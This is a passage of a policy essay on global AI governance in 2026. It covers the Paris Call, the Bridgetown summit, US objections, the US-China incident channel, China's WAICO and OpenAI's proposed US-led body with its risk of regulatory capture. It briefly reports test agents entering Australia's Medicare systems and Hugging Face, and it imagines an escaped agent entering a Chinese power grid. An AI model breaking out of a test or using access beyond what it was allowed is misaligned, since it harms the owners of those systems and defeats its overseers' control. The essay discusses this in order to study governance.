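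A briefing creates no obligations, but France's argument could matter later because the Council can bind every UN member without a new treaty. In 2004, for example, it ordered all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. It could in theory also order them to license frontier AI. Such a resolution would need nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China responded to France's argument from opposite positions, and Kratsios warned at the meeting against any drift towards global governance.

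### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron tried again on 9 November with a smaller group that included companies. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) reports about fifty participants, some of them online. The US Treasury secretary took part, but the United States did not sign the declaration. The Élysée published it as a press release, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

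The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as nine countries, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google and Meta are not on that list. Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed.

The signatories agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. The shutdown promise is relevant to the Medicare breach, which an internal model caused.

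The Dutch government classes the Paris Call as a "diplomatic statement". It is not a treaty, so parliaments do not ratify it and no signatory can take another to court for breaking it. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions. The text also qualifies several promises. For example, developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate", and the parties will only explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The Call is less ambitious than the institution Stubb and Støre had asked for seven weeks earlier.

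A voluntary promise can still gain some legal force through national law. A regulator might treat a company's false claim to follow the Paris Call as deceptive, or a court might use the declaration to decide what a careful developer should have done. Macron wants to go further and make market access conditional on agreement with its principles. The EU could do this by passing a law, as it did with the AI Act.

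### Bridgetown and the one-year deadline

Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres asked states to develop, within a year, a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework" for managing AI risks, in a speech quoted by Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He wanted the framework to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not afford these measures themselves.

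Countries would use the framework to build their own systems for managing AI, and Gill says it would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres does not want a single model for everyone. This makes the one-year deadline more realistic. But Guterres also asked for credible, independent oversight, and a framework that each country adapts for itself gives nobody the right to oversee another country's laboratories.

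Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to finish the work. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* says Guterres will recommend that the next secretary-general pay special attention to controlling AI.

The hosts also issued a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants proposed that neighbouring countries share pools of AI chips. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* calls the document a political appeal, not an agreement. A proposed UN fund for AI capacity would seek about 3 billion dollars in initial pledges, but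 the text names no donors. The newspaper found no evidence of a commitment from Washington or Beijing.

### Why the US government rejects global governance

MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025) reports that in February 2025 the Trump administration declined to sign a Paris summit's declaration on AI, which about 60 countries supported. A year later the administration joined China and 84 other countries in a declaration in New Delhi. That text contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). The administration has also agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents. It evidently accepts voluntary statements and talks between governments, but not an institution with authority over American AI.

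Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" of AI. When the General Assembly voted on the scientific panel the following February, an American diplomat said that even the panel was an overreach of the UN's mandate. The administration has made at least four separate arguments, about democratic consent, bureaucracy, secrets and competition.

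Americans who dislike a federal AI law can vote against the politicians who passed it, but they cannot vote out the UN secretary-general or the delegates of 192 other countries, many of which do not hold free elections. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, so states that together have less than a tenth of the world's people could form a two-thirds majority. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House complained that international bodies had promoted vague codes of conduct with cultural agendas that did not fit American values. An institution that set safety standards might have to settle the disagreement between China and the United States over what chatbots may say.

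One objection is that an international bureaucracy would be slow, cautious and hard to abolish. In New Delhi, Kratsios argued that AI could not bring a better future under bureaucratic and centralised control. In Paris in 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that established companies may ask for safety rules to keep out competitors. The UN's record partly supports the administration's position. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, and shortly before the Bridgetown summit they extended those talks until 2028. But the UN received the scientific panel's first report less than a year after founding the panel. Delay seems to come mainly from disagreement between governments, and it will be worst for the strongest powers.

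Secrecy is a more practical worry, because verification might require inspectors to see model files, security systems or military projects, and some inspectors could be working for a rival's intelligence service. The Action Plan accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance. A thief can run a stolen model immediately, which makes it more useful than a stolen photograph of a factory. National testers could protect the secrets by examining the model and sending only their results abroad, but other countries would then have to trust the testers.

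The argument from competitive advantage is the most candid. The Action Plan aims for unchallenged American dominance in technology, and a country that expects to win a race has less reason to stop it. In the earlier game, each state gets 3 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If the United States were far enough ahead to get 3.5 when both race, it would prefer the race even to a perfectly enforced treaty. If racing also brought an expected loss of D, it would get 3.5 − D and prefer the treaty once D exceeded 0.5. A modest American lead can therefore prevent an agreement, but American officials could still come to prefer one if they judged the race to be modestly more dangerous.

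### Consent, exit and risks nobody chose

Supporters of a global body reply that a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. This safeguard is real, since the United States has never joined the 1982 treaty on the law of the sea, although several presidents from both parties supported it.

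A country's consent when it joins an institution doesn't cover everything the institution does later, and AI standards would have to change often. The World Health Organization has a partial solution. Amendments to its main rules on epidemics bind every member that does not reject them by a deadline, and the United States rejected a set of amendments in July 2025. An AI institution could offer its members the same choice, but its standards would then not apply in countries that rejected them, possibly including those with the most advanced laboratories.

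States can also leave. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, and in the same month Trump ordered its withdrawal from 66 other international organisations and agreements, including the climate treaty. No American administration could plausibly claim that an institution like the one in the Finnish-Norwegian call would trap it. But this reply is less convincing for a more powerful institution. Guerreschi and the MIRI draft both make leaving difficult because a country that can quit at short notice can restart a dangerous project just as quickly. If supporters promise an easy exit, the institution could not enforce a lasting ban.

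The best reply is that countries without a treaty already live with risks they did not choose. Australians had no say when OpenAI tested an agent that could enter their health statistics portal. The United States once made a similar complaint about a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes were damaging crops and forests in Washington State. In 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible and ordered controls on the smelter. It ruled that no state may let people use its territory in ways that cause serious injury by fumes in another state.

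That case supports a duty to prevent harm abroad and to compensate for any that occurs. It gives less support to a permanent global institution, because two governments settled the dispute through a temporary tribunal that both had agreed to. A similar arrangement between Australia and the United States might be enough for damage like the Medicare breach. Such an arrangement would be useless after a catastrophe that caused mass death, because compensation would come too late and the victims could be in every country. The sovereignty objection is therefore strong against a body that regulates ordinary AI products, but much weaker against one that only tries to prevent catastrophic harm.

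### The complaint of smaller states

Smaller countries also appeal to sovereignty, but many of them do so to ask for an international body. Guterres said in Bridgetown that the most exposed countries should help shape decisions, not just adapt to those made elsewhere, according to ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA* (2026). Without a global institution, most countries would be left to follow rules made in Washington, Brussels or Beijing, or the terms of service of a few companies.

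Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants AI companies to pay if their agents hack a Barbadian bank. She also wants her government to buy a company's models only if it gets a "kill switch" that can cut off access to them in an emergency. A contract could provide this for a model that runs on the company's own servers. The switch would not work on downloaded models, or against an agent working for someone else that attacks the bank from another country. It could also threaten liberty, because governments that shut down the internet before elections could do the same with AI. The contract would therefore need to define an emergency and let users challenge the decision in court.

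Barbados has little power to insist on such terms alone. It has fewer than 300,000 people, while the EU's AI Act covers a market about 1,600 times as large. Barbados would also struggle to check whether a company was complying. Gill said that high-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, and low-income countries have six.

At the Global Dialogue, Costa Rica's delegate proposed that countries start by agreeing, before the 2027 meeting, on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and ways to test models in several languages, according to a United Nations transcript. Countries could later recognise each other's tests and certificates. A small country could then rely on a test done in Singapore or Canada without paying for its own laboratory, though it would still want to check how the model worked in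 its own languages.

A new institution would not automatically give smaller states more influence. Macron's proposal to tie market access to the Paris Call could force companies in dozens of countries to follow a text their governments did not help write. The MIRI draft would leave the main decisions to two governments. In the General Assembly, Barbados has the same vote as the United States, but the Assembly cannot order an AI company to do anything. Mottley might get her kill switch sooner by negotiating contracts together with other Caribbean governments, which would not require a new institution or American consent.

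## The US-China AI dialogue and China's proposed AI organisation

The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent, according to the first report of the UN's scientific panel (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). An agreement between the two governments could therefore cover most frontier AI without the UN's help. In 2026 they agreed to discuss AI risks and to set up a channel for AI incidents. China also founded an international AI organisation, which the United States has not joined.

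### The September agreement

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but held no more for two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls this gap remarkable given the growing number of incidents. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that their governments should talk about AI again, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (Xinhua, 2026).

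The two leaders met in Washington that September. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. China's foreign ministry described both commitments in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but used "AI" instead of "SI". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "SI", Trump's term for AI in general.

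The agreement put no limits on what either country could build. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open American AI to China while he believed his country was at least a year ahead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

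### What officials said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, for about an hour, during a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention the incident channel or military AI. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, rather than for AI specifically.

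The next day, American officials described more ambitious results. Trump said he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody explained what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. But VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

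Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, both quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. If a commander approved an attack by 500 drones and software then chose every target, the attack would satisfy the second version but not the first. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

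In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden made a narrower promise that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House put this in writing and that an official Chinese summary echoed it. It is easier to hold a government to a written promise, but neither country gained a way to check the other's command systems.

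The rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, believes Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead, but that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing, thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). An incident channel fits that approach because both countries can use it without giving up any capability.

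### How an incident channel could work

Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the September fact sheet did not define "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor who spoke to the news agency AFP before the Shenzhen meeting, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash.

American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. That threshold would keep out trivial reports, but it would probably also exclude useful warnings about incidents such as the Medicare breach. The governments could instead report any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into the other country's public services or infrastructure, but they would then have many more cases to investigate.

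It also matters who answers the calls. Bessent led the American preparations, and a presidential order in June had already directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity. China's foreign ministry led its side of an earlier AI dialogue, with support from the agencies for science, industry and the internet, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. If both countries kept these arrangements, finance officials would be calling diplomats, and neither group can shut down an AI agent or repair a power station. Each country would need a duty officer who could reach AI companies, cyber defenders and the military at any hour.

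The officer would also need permission to reply. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although a direct line had linked their ministries for years.

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what the two sides would tell each other. A useful warning would include when the agent got in, which systems it reached, which internet addresses it used and how to stop it, but the sender would not have to hand over the model. The victim might be more reluctant to share details, because explaining how the agent got in would show a rival which security flaws work.

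Neither government has explained how it would authenticate a warning. A phone call would be risky because AI can imitate an official's voice. A written message with a digital signature would be safer. Each government would create two matching keys, keep the private one secret and give the public one to the other government in person. The sender would use its private key to produce a signature that depends on the exact text. The recipient would check the signature with the sender's public key, and the check would fail if anyone had changed a word.

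The agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained credentials there, so each government should keep its private key on a device with no network connection. Even then, the signature would show only who sent the message and that nobody had altered it, so the sender could still be lying.

### An agent in the power grid

Suppose an American company is testing a new model, and one of its agents escapes and enters the control system of a power grid in southern China. At 2 a.m. Chinese engineers trace the activity to American servers, but they cannot tell whether it is an accident or the start of an attack. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing warns that governments could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation. With a working channel, the night might go like this:

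1. China sends the agent's internet addresses and asks whether the United States recognises them.
2. American officials identify the company and tell it to stop the agent.
3. At 3 a.m. the United States replies that the agent escaped from a test and that the company will shut it down at 3.30. It lists the files and accounts the agent created.
4. Chinese engineers see the activity stop at 3.30 and remove what the agent left behind.

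This could prevent a blackout even if China did not believe the explanation. But the shutdown shows only that someone in the United States could control the agent, because American military hackers could also have stopped their own attack on time.

Say that China initially puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 20 per cent. A guilty government would deny it as readily as an innocent one, so a denial should leave that estimate unchanged. Now suppose independent investigators can read the company's records. The records look innocent in 90 per cent of real accidents, and an attacker manages to fake innocent records 10 per cent of the time. If the investigators find innocent-looking records, the chance of an attack falls to

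(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.027

or slightly under 3 per cent.

Chinese investigators have no right to see an American company's records, and Trump's remarks in September suggest he would not give them one. The two governments could choose investigators from a third country, but they would have to do so before an accident, while neither was accusing the other.

Messages sent over a US-China AI hotline would be harder to verify than those sent over older hotlines, because Beijing cannot watch what happens inside an American data centre. During the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours, Washington used its hotline to tell Moscow that American planes were flying to a damaged US ship and not joining the fighting. Soviet ships in the Mediterranean could check this by watching where the planes went.

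A warning is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because an attacker would rarely alert its victim. But a government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI took twelve weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. The US and China could each require companies to report an escaped agent to their own government within, say, 24 hours. I think that would improve the channel more than any technical feature.

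The channel would help least if someone in a third country had downloaded the model. If a criminal in Europe used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American power grid, China could truthfully say it did not control the agent, but the United States might not believe it.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed its founding agreement a year later in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The founders include China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian states among the founders.

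Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation that will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and promote AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's reports mention no power to inspect laboratories, license models or punish members, and do not explain how members will vote or who will pay. Tanner and colleagues note that Chinese officials have presented WAICO mainly as a way for countries to cooperate on innovation. On this evidence, it looks more like a development agency than an AI version of the IAEA, and it could not stop China or Russia from training a dangerous model.

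In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi calls WAICO an answer to the call of the Global South. Governments do want help building AI capacity. In the consultations before the UN's Geneva meeting, they were the only group to put it first, while most other groups put safety first. A country with few engineers and data centres may care more about training and chips than about superintelligence. Guterres attended the signing and said the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

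Tanner and colleagues think China wants to build an "alternative institutional structure" for governing AI. The fear is that China could use money, staff and cheap technology to steer WAICO and spread its own technical standards. A member that ran its public services on Chinese systems would find it hard to oppose Beijing later. WAICO is also unlikely to criticise surveillance because its founders include China, Russia and Belarus.

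It is too early to say whether China has captured WAICO. Hosting the organisation proves little, since the United States hosts the UN General Assembly and often loses votes there. Joining does not commit a country to China's side either. Kazakhstan, a founding member, also signed the Finnish-Norwegian call and joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure chip and mineral supplies. A better test will be whether WAICO's members can outvote China and whether its staff ever publish criticism of a Chinese company's model.

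### Two powers first, or everyone?

The MIRI draft starts with Washington and Beijing, and OpenAI has suggested a US-led body that would include China. The argument for starting with these two governments is that no limit on frontier AI can work without them. Two governments can also agree on a text faster than 193 can. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Other states then negotiated changes, including a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. But those powers still have their weapons, so the smaller states gained less than they had asked for.

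An AI agreement between two powers could similarly exclude other countries. Trump described the guardrails as something for "the two of us". The incident channel would not have warned Australia about the Medicare breach, because it does not include Australia. The United States and China could fix this by promising to alert any country whose systems an agent enters. This would not require them to share technology or create an institution.

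It would be harder to get the two governments to address domestic surveillance. Geopolitechs reports that surveillance technologies and human rights were among the concerns at the earlier dialogue, but Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions neither. Xi's demand that AI remain under human control does not protect a dissident, because AI that police officers use to read her messages is still under human control. Both governments are also reluctant to discuss the work of their intelligence agencies.

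Universal membership would give excluded countries a say, but it would not necessarily protect people from their own governments. Every UN member could help negotiate the cybercrime convention, yet it requires the countries that join to have interception powers. To prevent catastrophes, it makes sense for the two leading powers to agree first, provided other countries can amend the text before joining. People whose main worry is surveillance have more to gain from independent courts and from treaties among governments that already accept limits on their own power.

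## OpenAI's proposed US-led body and the problem of capture

On 13 May 2026, hours before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States, with China as a member. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), he said it could resemble the IAEA. One way to build it would be to link the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests AI models, with similar institutes abroad.

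The US-led body that OpenAI proposes would supervise OpenAI, among other companies. OpenAI's support might help to win over a US government that rejects global governance, but it also raises the question of who would control the body. A company may be able to capture a regulator without bribing anyone, by supplying most of the regulator's information, staff and ideas.

### What OpenAI has asked for

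Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a US-led international AI forum with G7 leaders in June and set out a "simple framework" for it in the Financial Times at the start of July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would set safety standards, analyse AI's capabilities and dangers, and restrain laboratories that might otherwise race unsafely. Altman modelled it on aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA.

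The forum's main incentive would be access to AI. Countries that accepted its rules would get stable access to the most advanced models, according to ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”* (2026). The Greek business newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos adds that companies in those countries would need regular certification to keep their access.

China's place in the plan is unclear. After the G7 lunch, Lehane spoke of a forum for "the different democratic countries" (Semafor, *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, 2026). A month later, his *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) called for a global approach built on democratic values and did not mention China. Lehane also did not explain who would pay for the forum, how its members would vote or how many seats companies would have.

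OpenAI's plan for the United States gives a better idea of how much supervision it would accept. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes that Congress fund CAISI to test the most capable models before their release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without a penalty. Developers would hire their own independent auditors every year. Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

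Other OpenAI texts go further. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) said that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), published on 9 September, called for mandatory national rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. It also called for companies to notify other organisations promptly if a model under test broke into their systems. The June blueprint's incident-reporting duty had covered only deployed models, so it would probably have missed the Medicare breach, which OpenAI reported to Australia the day after Lehane's article appeared.

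### Chesterman and Hall's alternative

Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, replied to Altman within days. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) accept that a US-led forum would be better than leaving each country to improvise, but object that Altman's article did not mention the UN, where every country has a seat. Both were involved in the UN's advisory body on AI, so they have a stake in this argument too.

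They want an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would gather evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, help governments build expertise, and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. Willing countries such as Britain, India and Singapore could start it with scientists, civil society groups and responsible companies. The agency would need the United States and China in the long run, but neither could delay its launch.

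| | OpenAI's forum | Chesterman and Hall's agency |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A US-led group of governments, experts and others | A coalition of states, scientists, civil society and companies, in which companies do not set the terms |
| Who faces checks | AI laboratories, and companies that want access to their models | Developers, through common standards for tests and incident reports |
| What happens to rule-breakers | They lose access to the models | No penalty described |
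| Who can appeal | No procedure described | No procedure described |

The penalty in OpenAI's design would work best against customers. A Kenyan hospital that lost its certification could lose a tool it relied on, but a laboratory that broke the rules would still have its own model. The forum would need another penalty for laboratories, such as a ban on selling to members. China would also lose less than Kenya if the forum excluded it, because China has its own models.

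Chesterman and Hall's agency would be less able to hurt the hospital, but also less able to stop a reckless laboratory. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) points to a possible solution from finance. The Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering, and countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted, which damages their access to financial markets. National regulators enforce the Basel standards for banks. Either AI body could write standards and leave governments to punish violations.

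The lack of an appeal matters more in the US-led version because most of the leading laboratories would be American. A foreign company that lost access might have to complain to its competitors' government. Neither the hospital nor its patients would have any obvious right to a hearing.

### How a company captures its regulator

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research and nine the management of information. The experts worried most that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that gave some goals too much weight. The study shows how these experts think influence works, but 17 interviews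 are not enough to establish how often it changes a decision.

A new international agency might have to decide whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack. The developer would know how to get the best performance from the model and would already have seen the results of its own tests. If the agency could not repeat those tests, the developer could influence its conclusion by choosing what to show. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, describes a gap in expertise between AI companies and the bodies meant to keep them in check.

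The agency then tries to close the gap by hiring people from AI companies. They bring useful knowledge, but they may share their old colleagues' assumptions or hope to return to industry for a much higher salary. OpenAI's blueprint would encourage industry experts to serve temporary "tours of duty" in government. Research on lobbying provides good evidence that such connections are worth money. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) used US lobbying records to follow former Senate staff who had become lobbyists. When the senator they had worked for left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by an average of 24 per cent. They knew as much as before, so clients had evidently been paying for access as well as knowledge.

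The agency also needs money. If companies fund it voluntarily, a large donor can threaten to stop giving, and staff may avoid conflict with that donor even if it never does. Donated computing power creates the same dependence, because the agency could not run its tests without it.

Companies may already have drafted the standards the agency will use by the time it writes its first rules. OpenAI helped to found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria for assessing AI. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the company's work in about eight other standards and industry groups. This work is public, and the drafters need the knowledge of engineers from AI companies. But a small charity cannot send someone to all those meetings. If nobody at a meeting works on wrongful arrests, for example, the standard may include a detailed test for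 cyberattacks and none for facial recognition errors.

Finally, the rules may suit large companies because only they can afford to comply. An audit that costs 5 million dollars would take 0.05 per cent of a company's revenue if it earns 10 billion dollars, but half if it earns 10 million. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found a similar effect when they tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites around the start of the EU's data protection law in 2018. Use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to drop the smaller suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, though most of these changes had faded by the end of the year. Lehane would address this problem in AI by applying frontier safety rules only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. This would protect most start-ups, but not a new company about to cross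 the threshold.

Even partial capture can make an agency ineffective. In the earlier game, restraint is the better choice when p × c, the chance of detection times the penalty, is above 1. If an honest agency would catch half of all violations and impose a penalty of 3, p × c is 1.5. If friendly inspectors overlook 40 per cent of the violations they would otherwise have found, p falls to 0.3 and p × c to 0.9. Racing is then the better choice, even though the agency still catches 30 per cent of violations.

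### Capture by states and by staff

Powerful states can capture an institution in much the same way. In 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the Brazilian head of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. It accused him of mismanagement, but he said the United States objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. The United States was responsible for 22 per cent of the budget, and members feared losing that money. They dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not get his job back.

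State influence can also be routine. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2015), in *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, examined up to 314 loan arrangements between the International Monetary Fund and 101 countries from 1992 to 2008. Countries with a temporary seat on the UN Security Council received about 30 per cent fewer conditions on their loans. The researchers concluded that the Fund's largest shareholders wanted influence over the Council. A US-led AI forum could face similar pressure to certify a country whose vote the US needed, or to withhold a model from a country in a trade dispute with the US.

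An institution's own staff can capture it too. The UN Office for Project Services is funded by fees for managing projects, and it built up large reserves because those fees exceeded its costs. Its managers put about 60 million dollars into ventures linked to one British businessman, and auditors later doubted that the office would recover much of the money. The head of the office resigned in 2022. Staff at an AI agency might have an interest in exaggerating a danger to get a bigger budget, or in keeping a licensing system that was no longer useful.

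### The AI for Good Global Commission

The ITU launched its AI for Good Global Commission in July 2026 to widen access to AI and strengthen trust in it. The commission's co-chairs are President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, a software company that sells AI agents. Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026) lists all 44 founding members, none of whom is from OpenAI. Twenty-seven run, finance or represent individual companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese firm ZTE, and one more heads a mobile industry association. Eight come from national governments and six from intergovernmental organisations.

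The other two members have links to non-profit groups. One chairs an organisation of business leaders and advises the IKEA Foundation, and the other is a priest who heads a technology foundation. No commission member represents a university or a human rights group. Within a week of the launch, more than 45 organisations and experts had signed ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), which asked for independent civil society and academic participation in the commission itself. The signatories argued that companies and governments too often consult civil society and academics only after setting priorities.

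Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, one of the signatories, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, that groups working with vulnerable people are often the first to hear when AI harms those people. A commission without such groups might therefore learn about failures later.

Benioff says the commission brings together people who build and deploy AI, shape policy and represent communities, according to Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026). The AI for Good Global Commission also promises that new members will broaden its perspectives. There is a reasonable case for including so many executives. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, thinks binding global rules are essentially unachievable for now, which leaves national rules and the policies that companies apply to users everywhere. If he is right, the commission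 needs to include the people who write those company policies.

The AI for Good Global Commission cannot make rules, inspect a laboratory or fine anyone, so a company would gain much less from steering it than from steering a licensing agency. Its mandate includes working with industry, so the presence of executives does not show that it has been captured. Companies are more likely to influence its agenda. Its *Strategic Overview* lists the concentration of computing power and data among the subjects it will study. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have a large commercial interest in that subject, and none of the founding members represents a group that campaigns against their dominance. Governments might treat the resulting advice as the UN's view.

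### Which remedies would help

The best evidence on independent evaluators comes from Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the state regulator and 473 plants. In the treatment group, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution.

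OpenAI's blueprint resembles the old Gujarat system in that developers would hire their own auditors. The blueprint includes common standards, and CAISI would certify the organisations that carry out separate technical assessments. In September OpenAI also endorsed a California bill requiring AI auditors to register and be independent. But an auditor can meet every formal requirement and still worry about losing a client. An international body could assign evaluators itself and give them a legal right to see unreleased models. This would make mandatory testing of the kind in the Finnish-Norwegian call much harder to capture.

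Fees set by a formula would prevent companies from rewarding a friendly agency. Each laboratory might pay according to the compute it used for training. Yet the OPCW had a formula, and American money still gave Washington influence. A reserve would help the agency survive a dispute. If a member that supplies 22 per cent of the budget stops paying, a reserve worth half a year's spending will cover the gap for a little over two years. The reserve would need a cap and outside control, given what happened at the UN Office for Project Services.

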